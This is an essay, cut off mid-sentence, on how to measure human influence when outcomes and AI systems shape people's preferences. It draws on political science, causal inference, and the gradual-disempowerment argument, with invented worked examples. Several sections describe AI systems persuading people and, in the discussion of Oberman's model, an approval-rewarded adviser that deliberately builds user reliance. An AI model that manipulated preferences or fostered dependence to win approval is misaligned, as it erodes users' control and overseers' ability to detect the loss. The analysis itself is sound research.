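# Measuring human influence when outcomes and AI systems shape human preferences

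## Why shaped preferences make influence hard to measure

One way to measure how much influence people have over their society is to ask how much its outcomes would change if people wanted something different. Political scientists call this responsiveness. For example, people had some influence over the minimum wage if it went up because public support for a higher wage grew, but none if it would have stayed the same whatever people thought.

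The method treats preferences as an input from outside the system. This is usually a fair approximation over a few months, but not over years, because outcomes also change preferences. People get used to the laws and prices they live with. They learn what to want partly from newspapers, advertisers and politicians, and now also from artificial intelligence (AI). Recommender systems choose which posts and videos people see, and people talk with chatbots about work, politics and their relationships. A society's institutions and AI systems could change what people ask for over several years, and the society could then give them exactly that. Whether people in that society have much influence depends on how one treats the changed preferences, and more than one way is defensible.

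### Responsiveness and congruence

People easily confuse responsiveness with congruence, which is how closely an outcome matches what people currently want, whatever caused the match. The confusion is also common in the academic literature. *Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, a review of research on political representation, attributes it to two groups of scholars who study the same link between opinion and politics with different methods, and proposes definitions of the two terms that do not overlap.

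*"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) defines both terms with formulas. Let Y be what a legislator does and Y* what their constituents want. Congruence is a function of the distance Y − Y* and is highest when that distance is zero. Responsiveness is the slope β in the regression Y = α + βY* + e, where α is a constant and e stands for everything else that affects the legislator. If legislators ignore opinion, β is zero.

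One government can be more responsive than another to changes in its citizens' preferences and still set a policy further from what they want. In Matsusaka's example, two places both start with a minimum wage of $11. Citizens of place A want $10 and citizens of place B want $8. Then everyone's preferred wage rises by a dollar, to $11 in A and $9 in B. The government of A does nothing, so its responsiveness is 0. The government of B raises the wage to $12, so its responsiveness is a perfect 1. But A now has exactly the wage its citizens want, while B's wage is $3 higher than its citizens want and would have been only $2 higher if the government had done nothing.

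To find out whether a steep slope and high congruence go together in practice, Matsusaka collected 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in ten American states. Opponents of each law later forced a referendum on it, so the returns show how each district voted on the same law as its legislator. Legislators sided with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. The slope for the whole sample was 1.08, meaning that one more percentage point of support in a district went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote by its legislator. Both figures suggest some representation. But when Matsusaka calculated them separately for each law and chamber, a steep slope did not predict high congruence across the 66 resulting pairs. When groups of legislators were compared, the group with the steeper slope was sometimes the less congruent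 one. Laws that end up in a referendum are more controversial than most, so the 66 percent may not carry over to ordinary legislation. The choice of laws is less likely to explain the mismatch between the two measures, which also follows from their formulas.

People can also get what they want without having caused it. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) defends this reading of American politics against a critic, Peter Enns. He argues that average citizens often get the policies they want because economic elites often want the same ones, which makes average citizens "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". How well this describes the United States is disputed, but high congruence between policy and people's preferences is still possible when those people have no influence.

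Matsusaka's β is a correlation across districts, but influence also requires that a change in preferences would cause a change in the outcome. The outcome need not be a vote or a law. Wlezien's *On Policy Responsiveness* distinguishes what governments decide from what then happens in the world, which the public may care about more. The two are closely linked for abortion access, where governments control most of what happens, but less so in many other areas. The wider sense of outcome matters for AI because an automated system can change prices, hiring or the news without a legislature voting on it.

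### Gradual disempowerment

Much of the recent interest in measuring human influence comes from the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that people could slowly lose influence without an AI takeover or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, and they give two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labor and thought, which gives people an implicit influence that is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. Because people account for most of the demand and most of the supply, an economy that stopped serving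 them would have trouble functioning. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Where governments need citizens less, as in states that live on oil income, citizens tend to have less influence over them.

If AI systems take over the labor and the thinking, both kinds of steering weaken. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing rewards that already run against human interests, such as the profits from addictive media. Losses in one system spread to the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for rules that suit them and to build public support for those rules. By the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, possibly not even enough to stay alive. The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how far the process has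 gone.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on both of the concepts above, under different names. They define a system's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want, which is congruence, and describe disempowerment as an inability to influence outcomes, which is a lack of responsiveness. In the economy the two would probably decline together, since people with no income get neither what they want nor a say in what firms produce. Culture is a harder case because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, it "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them". If AI systems write most of the stories, recommend most of the news and keep people company, a culture could change a great deal and still satisfy the people in it, because their preferences would have changed with it.

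They reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare, even if culture largely determines preferences. That is true, but it addresses welfare rather than influence, and a population can be comfortable and have no influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by describing humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine people's future. On this view, people can lose control by becoming unable to reach their goals or by becoming unable to set them.

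Proposals for measuring the loss of influence mostly concern people's ability to reach goals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the AI share of economic output, the share of popular content made by humans, and the complexity of legislation. They add that many of these societal systems have no external reference point for measuring alignment. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that AI adoption figures do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them, since programmers who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. Another post, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, points out that the argument depends on how well societal systems serve people today, so an error in measuring that affects everything after it.

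Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research institute RAND, note in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics of human agency exist. They propose counting decisive coalitions (groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice) and tracking their size and how many of their members are human. They list three ways AI can reduce human agency: fewer humans hold decision-making roles, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, and AI systems control which options reach the humans. The list does not include changes in what the humans want. A committee would still count as a fully human coalition if all its members got their opinions from the same AI adviser.

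### How preferences come to depend on outcomes and on AI

Economists call a preference endogenous if the system whose response to preferences is being measured helped to produce it. The idea is much older than current AI. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed models and evidence from experiments, anthropology and history on how markets and other economic institutions shape tastes and values. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, preferences help determine economic outcomes, and the structure of society in turn affects preferences. In its main example, people's attitudes toward risk depend on how much market risk they have faced. An economist who asked whether that economy provides as much insurance as people want would be judging it by preferences it had helped to shape.

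One way this happens is through adaptive preferences, which shift toward what a person already has or thinks attainable. The standard illustration is the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the philosopher Jon Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. People also adapt knowingly and for good reasons. Suppose a town closes a bus line. In the first year, residents petition to get it back. Five years later, most of them have bought cars or moved, and few would vote to pay for a bus. The outcome now matches what residents want, although the town council did nothing to bring that about except wait. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences should count for less. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences*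 that many of them are fully rational.

AI can also change preferences without first changing any outcome. It can persuade, as when a chatbot argues someone out of a view, or select, as when a feed or a search summary shows a person some true things and leaves out others. Kulveit and colleagues expect more of both, with AI systems acting as conversation partners that shape ideas and as intermediaries that choose, interpret and personalize what people see. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are today.

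Small effects on individuals could add up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes one way this could happen. People working with AI might produce writing, plans or art whose values differ systematically from those of people working alone. The people using AI might also outcompete the others because they are faster. More and more economically and culturally important work would then express values that diverge from human ones, without anyone having chosen this.

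If people's preferences are first shaped to favor certain outcomes, and those outcomes then follow the preferences, responsiveness is circular. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this "circularity" in 1977. According to the encyclopedia article *Charles E. Lindblom*, the idea was that even in democracies, elites persuade the public to ask only for what elites already wish to give. Lindblom was thinking of business, but the measurement problem is the same with AI. A survey would find that the public wants a policy, the record would show that the government adopted it, and public opinion might even have shifted before the government acted.

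Ordinary research on representation has a mild form of this problem. The referendums Matsusaka studied took place some months after the legislators voted, and the campaigns in between may have changed what people thought. Matsusaka therefore reads the results as agreement with constituents' informed preferences, meaning those they hold after hearing the arguments. That is reasonable for a public campaign with two sides, but it would be harder to accept if one AI system had written most of the arguments.

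Most formal work covers lost ability, but changed preferences are a different kind of loss. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they had planned, and the probability of following it can grow with use. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds it reliable, stops checking, and a year later cannot find the way alone, but still wants to get to the same places. The paper leaves for future work the case where the relationship changes what the person wants.

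### Four ways to measure influence anyway

There are four main ways to handle preferences that move:

- With a fixed-preference measure, a researcher sets preferences to a chosen value, keeps them there and records the outcome.
- With a feedback measure, the researcher changes preferences once, lets outcomes and AI act on them, and records the later outcome.
- With a baseline measure, the researcher judges outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI influence in question.
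- With an attainability measure, the researcher counts which outcomes people could bring about across many possible goals, whatever they now want.

All four measures are thought experiments. Nobody can set a country's preferences by hand or rerun its history without AI, so a researcher would have to estimate each quantity from surveys, experiments or a model. Some existing work combines the measures. Oberman compares what a person attains in the actual relationship with the AI to what they could have attained without it. This resembles a baseline measure, except that the yardstick is the person's initial goals. Oberman also defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee for every possible goal, whatever the adviser says, which is a kind of attainability measure.

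### A worked example

An invented society shows how far the four measures can disagree. The numbers come from no study and make the arithmetic easy.

Let p be how much of some policy the public wants and y how much of it the public gets, both on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI-run system administers the policy and also supplies much of the public's information about it. In both roles it pulls toward 0. As administrator it delivers an outcome halfway between what people want and 0:

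y = 0.5p

Next period's preference is a weighted average. People keep 70 percent of their previous view, move 20 percent of the way toward the outcome they have just lived with, and move 10 percent of the way toward the 0 that the system promotes:

next p = 0.7p + 0.2y + 0.1 × 0

The 0.2 represents adaptation and the 0.1 represents persuasion. The public starts out wanting the policy in full, with p at 100. Because y is half of p, the expression simplifies to 0.8p, so support falls by a fifth each period.

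| Period | Preference p | Outcome y | Gap to current preference | Gap to original preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 83.6 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 94.6 |

The outcome got worse in every period by the standard people began with, but someone who tracked only congruence would report steady improvement, because the gap between what people want and what they get fell from 50 points to 5.4. In Kulveit and colleagues' sense, the system has become better aligned. The gap narrowed only because preferences fell by 89 points while the outcome fell by 45.

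A regression would not reveal the problem either. The outcome is exactly half of the preference in every period, so a researcher who regressed y on p over these years would find a slope of 0.5 and a perfect fit. The researcher would correctly conclude that public opinion has a steady effect on policy, but would miss that the system has been pushing that opinion down.

Now take the four readings at period ten.

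With the fixed-preference measure, y is 30 if p is held at 60 throughout and 30.5 if p is held at 61, so measured influence is 0.5. The result is the same in every period, because holding preferences fixed removes both adaptation and persuasion. The measure correctly shows that the system passes on half of any given demand, but it stays at 0.5 even as the actual policy almost disappears.

For the feedback measure, we raise p by one point at the start only, say from 99 to 100, and do not intervene again. The extra point of support shrinks by a fifth each period, like the rest. After ten periods 0.107 of it remains, and the system passes on half of that, so y is 0.054 higher. If people change their minds today, it therefore has almost no effect on the policy ten periods later.

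*How to Make Causal Inferences with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data* (Blackwell and Glynn, 2018) distinguishes the step response, the effect of a permanent shift in a cause, from the impulse response, the effect of a one-time change. The fixed-preference reading is a step response. The feedback reading resembles an impulse response, but Blackwell and Glynn define the effect of an earlier change while holding the cause fixed in all later periods. In this society, that effect would be exactly zero at period ten, because y depends only on the current p. All of the 0.054 comes from letting the first change carry over into later preferences, which is what a feedback measure is meant to capture.

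The baseline measure compares the actual outcome with what people would have wanted in the same society without the AI system. In that society, people get what they want, so y = p. No one promotes 0, so people keep 80 percent of their previous view and still adapt by 20 percent to the outcome, giving next p = 0.8p + 0.2y. Since y equals p, both stay at 100. A one-point rise in the initial preference would still raise the outcome by a full point at period ten, about nineteen times its effect with the AI system. The actual outcome of 5.4 is 94.6 points below what people would have wanted. This equals the gap to the original preference only because nothing else in the example changes anyone's mind. In a real society, people would have changed some of their views anyway, so the two gaps would differ.

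The baseline reading also depends on what one removes. If one removes the persuasion but leaves the AI system in charge of the policy, people still adapt to its poor outcomes. Support then falls by a tenth each period instead of a fifth and ends at 34.9. Measured against that figure, the outcome falls short by 29.5 points instead of 94.6. The right measure of the shortfall depends on whether adapting to an outcome produced by an AI system counts as AI influence.

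The attainability measure is the range of values y could take if people could want anything from 0 to 100. That range is 0 to 50 at every date, whereas without the AI system it would be 0 to 100. The upper half of the scale has therefore been out of reach since the first period. The range has not shrunk since then, even though the society has moved from the top of it almost to the bottom. The measure also assumes that people could come to want the whole policy again, which is generous at period ten, when support is 10.7 and the persuasion is still running.

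Three variations on the example suggest that a researcher who kept only the best of these numbers would lose information each time. In the first, the AI system halves outcomes as before, but preferences stay fixed. In the second, outcomes match preferences exactly, but persuasion reduces support by a fifth each period. In the third, there is no AI system, and people lose interest in the policy at the same rate for their own reasons. All readings are for period ten.

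| Society | Outcome | Gap to current preference | Fixed-preference reading | Feedback reading | Gap to no-AI preference | Attainable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 94.6 | 0–50 |
| AI halves outcomes only | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 0–50 |
| AI persuades only | 10.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.107 | 89.3 | 0–100 |
| People change their own minds | 10.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.107 | 0 | 0–100 |

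The fixed-preference reading and the attainable range each have the same value in the original example as in the society where AI only halves outcomes, although people in that society get nearly ten times as much of the policy. Where AI only persuades, these two measures and congruence all show complete human influence, even though the policy falls from 100 to 10.7. The feedback reading does register that fall, but it is 0.107 whether an AI system talked people out of the policy or they lost interest by themselves, and most people would call only the first a loss of influence. Only the baseline measure distinguishes the two cases, but it depends on what people would have wanted if AI had not influenced them, which nobody can observe.

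Even when that figure is known, the baseline gap doesn't show whether people have a reason to oppose the system. Suppose that an AI system ignores public opinion entirely and keeps the outcome at 5.4, while the public still wants 100. The gap to the no-AI preference is 94.6, the same as in the original example. But these people can see that they are not getting what they want, so they have a reason to organize against the system. In the original example, people are within 5.4 points of what they now want and have very little to complain about.

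## The case for holding preferences fixed

An AI system can reduce people's influence by making outcomes depend less on what they want, or by changing what they want. The main argument for a fixed-preference measure is that power over outcomes and power over preferences are different things, and a single number for both can't show which has changed. Holding preferences fixed makes it possible to measure power over outcomes separately.

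Suppose a city's landlords let AI software set rents, and tenants want rents to fall. If the software ignores vacancies and complaints, tenants have lost power over rents. If a chatbot instead convinces tenants that high rents are good for the city, they could still bring rents down by changing their minds again. If the city government knew only that tenants' influence had declined, it would not know whether to look at the software or the chatbot.

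Holding preferences fixed also spares the researcher from judging which preferences are desirable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give people's political beliefs as a possible example of something that is easy to manipulate and whose right value is hard to specify. They call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task". With a fixed-preference measure, a researcher can ask whether people would get something without deciding whether they should want it.

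Research on voting power has long worked this way. The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck, which he defined as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2003) illustrates the difference with a group of boys who vote each day on what to do in the afternoon. The leader's little brother has no vote, but he gets what he wants more often than the boys who vote, because he tends to like the same things as the leader.

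In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020) define a committee member's influence as the probability that a random change in the member's preferences would change the decision. They deliberately leave open why the preferences change. The member might have had second thoughts, learned something new or sold their vote.

### Setting preferences in a causal model

In a causal model, each variable has a rule for how its causes produce it. Support for a policy might depend on last year's support, the outcome people have lived with and what chatbots have told them. To set support at 60, usually written do(p = 60), a researcher replaces that rule with the constant 60 and leaves every other rule alone. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this removes every arrow into support, as *On Efficient Inference of Causal Effects with Multiple Mediators* (2024) explains.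 The arrows out of support stay, so governments and AI systems still react to it but can no longer change it. The worked example used this operation to hold support at 60 and then at 61.

Finding a country where support happens to be 60 is different from holding support at 60, because whatever produced that level, such as a recession or a media campaign, may also have affected the policy directly.

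A total effect, by contrast, lets everything respond to the initial change. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes any effect of the extra aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is the difference between treated and untreated patients when everyone takes the same set dose of aspirin. A health service needs the total effect to know how much the drug helps under people's existing habits. To decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, it needs the direct effect with aspirin and without it.

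In this case, AI corresponds to the drug and preferences correspond to aspirin. AI's total effect on a policy includes its effect through changing people's preferences. If researchers hold preferences fixed, they measure only the effect AI has on the policy by other routes.

The distinction also applies when the initial change is in preferences. A feedback measure records the total effect of that change, while a fixed-preference measure also sets later values of support. Medical researchers face the same choice with treatments that patients take repeatedly. González-Pérez, Wanis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* that decision-makers often care more about the effect of keeping to a treatment than of starting it. The corresponding question in politics is what people would get if they kept wanting something.

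This question is hard to answer from historical records. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) distinguishes static treatments, which someone fixes in advance, from dynamic ones, which change as conditions change. Real preferences behave like a dynamic treatment, because last year's policy partly results from earlier preferences and also affects this year's. A researcher who ignores last year's policy may mistake its effects for those of current opinion, but simply controlling for it removes part of the effect of earlier opinion. Statistical methods exist for this situation, but they need good data on everything that affects both opinion and policy.

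The result can also depend on the value at which the researcher fixes preferences. Napel and Widgrén show this with three voters who choose a point between 0 and 1 by majority, so the middle voter's favorite point wins. Suppose two of them want 0.4 and 0.6. If the third wants 0.5, any small change in that voter's preference moves the outcome by the same amount, and Napel and Widgrén assign the voter a power of 1. If the third wants 0.2, the outcome is 0.4, a small change in that voter's preference doesn't affect it, and the voter's power is 0, even though the voting rule is the same. Because a single value can mislead, a careful researcher would try many.

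Kurz and colleagues average over all possible rankings of the options, treating each as equally likely. This works for comparing voting rules, but they warn against mistaking the averages for the influence members actually have in an institution, where preferences are never spread so evenly.

### Test values and initial preferences

People often confuse two versions of the fixed-preference approach. In the first, we fix preferences at any test value and work out what would happen. In the second, we judge everything that follows by the preferences people had at the start.

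Suppose that in 2026, 80 percent of a town's residents want a rail line. By 2036 support has fallen to 20 percent, and the town has no line. A researcher using test values asks whether the line would exist if support had stayed at 80 percent, and whether it would exist if support had been 20 percent throughout. If it would exist in the first case but not in the second, the town had full influence over the decision. A researcher who judged the outcome by the residents' initial preferences would instead count the missing line as a failure.

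Initial preferences can also be used to judge what people could still obtain, rather than what they have. If the council would build the line as soon as residents wanted it again, the residents have lost nothing in this sense. So two researchers who both use initial preferences can disagree about whether the town lost anything.

Pearl also defines the natural direct effect, which holds each patient's aspirin at the dose they would have taken without the drug. The equivalent for AI would hold preferences where they would have been without the AI, which makes it similar to the baseline measure.

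### Oberman's advice model

Oberman's model of an AI that can only give advice works out the fixed-preference approach in detail. The person's goals never change. What does change is reliance, written ε, which is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. After each round, reliance moves according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is the share of behavior that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance approaches 1.

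Suppose reliance starts at 0 and never fades, and every message has an η of 0.1. Reliance is 0.1 after one round and 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19 after two. After ten rounds it is about 0.65. If reliance instead fades by 5 percent a round, it is about 0.54 after ten rounds and eventually levels off at two thirds.

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can guarantee, which is what their best plan would achieve if the adviser sent the messages that were worst for them and reliance stayed at its current level. In the simplest example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. If the adviser keeps recommending the easy one, they do the hard task only when they don't follow the advice, so they can guarantee 1 − ε per round, where ε is their reliance. At a reliance of 0.65, they can guarantee 0.35,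 although their preferences haven't changed.

Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never raises the value a person can guarantee, whatever their goal. The proof assumes the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, which is realistic for a chatbot. It also assumes the person either obeys the advice or ignores it. A driver told to turn left might instead infer there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. People who use advice this way can guarantee at least as much as the model predicts, so the model may overstate their losses.

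Oberman's separate loss index uses only the person's initial goal. It measures the gap between what the person could have achieved at the outset without the AI and the best they can expect now, given the advice they actually receive. The loss can arise because the world is in a worse state, or because the person relies so much on the adviser that they cannot achieve what an independent person still could. A helpful adviser reduces the loss.

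The loss index can be zero even when the person can guarantee little. Suppose that reliance is 0.65 and the adviser always recommends the hard task. The person does the hard task every round, so the loss index is zero. But they can guarantee only 0.35, because they could not resist if the adviser began to recommend the easy task. Much like the little brother, the person is satisfied as long as someone else's choices happen to suit them.

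The timing of the measurement also matters. Suppose that the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that reliance returns to zero after each session. A message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. Users who rely on the adviser more also approve of its answers more, so the message raises approval by 0.01 in every later round of the session. The adviser discounts rewards by 5 percent per round. In a session of fifteen rounds, the later gains add up to about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. In sixteen rounds, they add up to about 0.102. The adviser's best policy therefore changes from never building reliance to building some when the session is extended from fifteen rounds to sixteen.

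In a sixteen-round session, the adviser sends one message that builds reliance, and the guaranteed value falls only from 1 to 0.99. With the same numbers but no resets, the adviser would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until reliance reached about 0.47. On the first day, a researcher would find zero reliance and full influence in both cases. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the starting level of reliance can rule out an almost total loss, because the loss depends on how far ahead the adviser plans. The researcher would therefore have to measure again as the relationship went on.

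None of this covers a person whose goals change. Oberman describes this case as "hands free and aim moved" and leaves it to future work. The paper's supplement connects it to the sociologist Steven Lukes's 1974 argument that one form of power is to shape what people want, and that people subject to it report no grievance.

### Objections

One objection is that the test value may be one that nobody would hold after years of experience. To work out what people would get if support stayed at 60 for a decade, the researcher has to imagine a public that lives with poor results and constant persuasion but never changes its mind. No policy could create such a public. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) gives an example where holding a variable at a set value is practical: a city sends technicians door to door to turn water heaters down below 120°F. The estimated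 effect of everyone having a cooler heater then forecasts what the city's plan would do. A fixed-preference reading describes how a system is built, as a crash test does for a car, but it can't forecast the effect of a policy in this way.

Researchers on voting power have had a similar dispute. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that power is an ability, so a measure of it should ignore what people want, just as salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. By the same reasoning, people who would get a policy if they kept wanting it have power over it, even if they will in fact stop wanting it. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that a measure should give impossible situations a weight of zero. They also denied that anyone can draw a firm line between being unable to do something and not wanting to. Someone with claustrophobia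 and someone who strongly prefers exercise both take the stairs instead of the elevator, and there is no clear point at which a strong aversion becomes a phobia.

Weighting test values by their plausibility makes sense when nobody would hold a value under any circumstances, but not when AI is the reason nobody holds it. If AI persuasion has made a demand almost unthinkable, and the system would have refused it anyway, giving that demand no weight removes a case in which people would have been powerless, so their measured influence rises. Researchers could base the weights on what people might have wanted without AI, but that requires the same unobservable comparison as a baseline measure. It seems better to keep the implausible values and report the results for each one.

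Initial preferences may also be mistaken. Suppose that residents oppose a charge for driving into the city center, the city introduces it anyway, and a year later most of them like it because the buses run on time. Judged by their initial preferences, the city should repeal the charge, even though most residents no longer want that. The problem gets worse over time, as people who held the initial preferences move away or die. An AI system that optimized for those preferences could also lock in the mistakes. This objection doesn't apply to the test-value version, which treats no preference as the correct one.

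The most serious objection is that the measure shows no loss when only preferences change. Lukes and Haglund raise it against the political scientist Keith Dowding, who followed Barry in separating power from luck. Dowding described property developers as "systematically lucky" when most local people go along with their plans. Lukes and Haglund reply that powerful actors help shape what people recognize as their interests, through ideology and media access. They cite the campaign to repeal the US estate tax, which supporters often presented as help for small farmers, although the very rich gained by far the most. If that campaign changed voters' minds and Congress then followed the voters, a fixed-preference measure would show only that Congress was responsive.

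Examples like this one rest on a judgment about people's real interests, and some of those voters may have opposed the tax on principle. But the gap in the measure doesn't depend on that judgment. In Kurz and colleagues' calculation, a committee member who has sold their vote to a lobbyist is exactly as influential as before, because the decision is still as sensitive to the preferences the member brings to it.

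The measure works better when people lose an ability along with the wish to use it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that some heavy users of AI will reach a state it calls preference inversion, in which they prefer to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it well enough alone, and discount or deny the loss. A satisfaction survey would find nothing wrong. The measure would detect the lost skill, because it depends on what would happen if these users wanted to do the task alone, and they would fail. It would show no loss for someone who kept the skill and had only stopped wanting to use it. Like the survey, Oberman's index would miss the lost skill, because it assumes that people's unaided ability stays the same.

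### Reporting preference drift separately

Defenders of the fixed-preference measure can accept that it misses changes in preferences, since it is meant to leave them out. They can reply that researchers should report preference drift as a second figure. For the invented society in the worked example, researchers would report that the system delivers half of whatever people want and that support for the policy fell from 100 to 10.7 over ten periods. Someone who saw both figures would not conclude that all was well.

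The second figure has to describe the drift itself, not the difference between AI's total effect on the outcome and its effect with preferences held fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) advises against this kind of subtraction, partly because the effect with a variable held fixed can depend on the chosen value. In the invented society, AI lowers the outcome at period ten by 94.6 points in total, but by 30 points with preferences held at 60 and by 50 with preferences held at 100. Subtraction would therefore attribute either 64.6 or 44.6 points of the loss to changed preferences, depending on which value is arbitrarily chosen.

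Reporting how far support moved avoids that problem but doesn't show what caused the drift. A fixed-preference measure can't show the cause either, because it removes every cause of preferences at once.

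## The case for letting preferences feed back

A feedback measure lets people change their minds again after the researcher's initial change to their preferences. The main argument for it is that people learn. Suppose the residents of a town come to want a swimming pool and the council builds one. Three years later they vote against a second pool because the first costs far more to run than expected. They had influence both times. A fixed-preference measure can show what the council would have done if residents had kept asking for pools regardless of cost, but real residents would not do that.

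Campaigners can also use the feedback measure to work out what they would gain by winning people over now. In the worked example, one extra point of initial support raises the outcome by 0.5 points immediately and by almost nothing ten periods later. Summed over all periods, the gain is 2.5 points, five times the immediate effect. Because the effect depends so heavily on when it is measured, researchers should report how it changes over time instead of a single number.

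Feedback can also increase influence. Suppose 51 percent of residents back a one-year trial of free buses, the trial goes well, and support rises to 70 percent. With 49 percent support, there would have been no trial, and residents would not have found out that they liked free buses. A fixed-preference measure leaves out the 19 points of support that the trial created.

### How politics forms preferences

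Researchers often expect a democracy to respond to its citizens' preferences, but they also find that those preferences depend on context, including how politicians and journalists present an issue. Lisa Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, calls this conflict the "dilemma of democratic competence" and attributes it to the expectation rather than to the citizens. She argues that representatives mobilize people, helping to create the groups and demands they then speak for. For example, tenants with complaints about different landlords may have no opinion on a rent law until a party proposes it and asks for their support. A researcher who subtracted the effect of the proposal would have no preference left to measure.

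The Democracy Paradox interview page *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022) describes a tension between wanting to control representatives and wanting them to be creative. A fully controlled representative is only a delegate who does what voters would have done, while a creative one also brings out things in voters that they had not thought of.

If representatives help form citizens' preferences, a good system can't be identified by how closely representatives match those preferences. Disch proposes judging a system by its reflexivity instead, which is roughly how much it prompts people to examine and object to the way others represent them. Many theorists share her doubts about this kind of responsiveness. According to *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015), empirical political scientists often treat responsiveness as a key sign of democratic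 quality, while normative theorists almost all reject it. But the article also advises theorists to show more respect for the opinions citizens already hold, even if those opinions were formed in imperfect circumstances. Discounting every opinion that has a social origin would leave few opinions to consider.

Psychologists have reached similar conclusions about private choices. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research and argues that people construct many preferences while choosing or answering questions. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two rates carry the same information. Choosing something can also make people like it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Schools, health campaigns and other institutions also change preferences on purpose,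 often with wide approval.

These findings are a reason against treating people's initial preferences as their true ones, because schools, campaigns and the wording of questions shaped those preferences too. The findings are a weaker reason against a fixed-preference measure that uses test values.

### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

Economists had a version of this argument over consumer goods. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that in rich societies, the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them. This can happen passively, when people see what their neighbors have bought, or actively, through advertising. He concluded that no one can justify more production by the wants it satisfies if it also created those wants. He compared economists who do so to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses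 to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that other people shape our wants but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He argued that people learn nearly all their wants from others, except those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and some pupils like poetry only because of their teachers. If such wants were unimportant, literature would be unimportant too, along with most of what people value in civilization.

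This is a good reply to Galbraith's claim that created wants are not urgent, but it is less effective against his narrower point about justification. Galbraith allowed that a society can have good reasons to satisfy wants with "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins". He objected only to justifying a process by the wants it satisfies when the same process created those wants. The same point applies to measuring influence. A taste for Jane Austen can matter a great deal to a reader, but a publisher who created that taste cannot cite the resulting sales as proof that readers control what gets published.

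Hayek replied to Galbraith that producers don't control wants. Each producer tries to, but so do its rivals, and consumers still choose among all the offers. He thought that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset it. He conceded that if producers could deliberately determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

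Both of Hayek's safeguards could fail with AI. If most people in a city ask the same assistant what to buy and how to vote, no rival makes a competing case in the same conversation. The example of other people would not offset the assistant's influence either, because they would have consulted it too. So the case for feedback is stronger when people have more independent sources of persuasion.

### Conditions for acceptable change

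A defender of feedback doesn't have to accept every change in preferences. Kanwal and Tran treat the path that a person's preferences take over time as the thing to govern. In their model, the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs all evolve together, and both the AI system's actions and the design of the interaction affect all three. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

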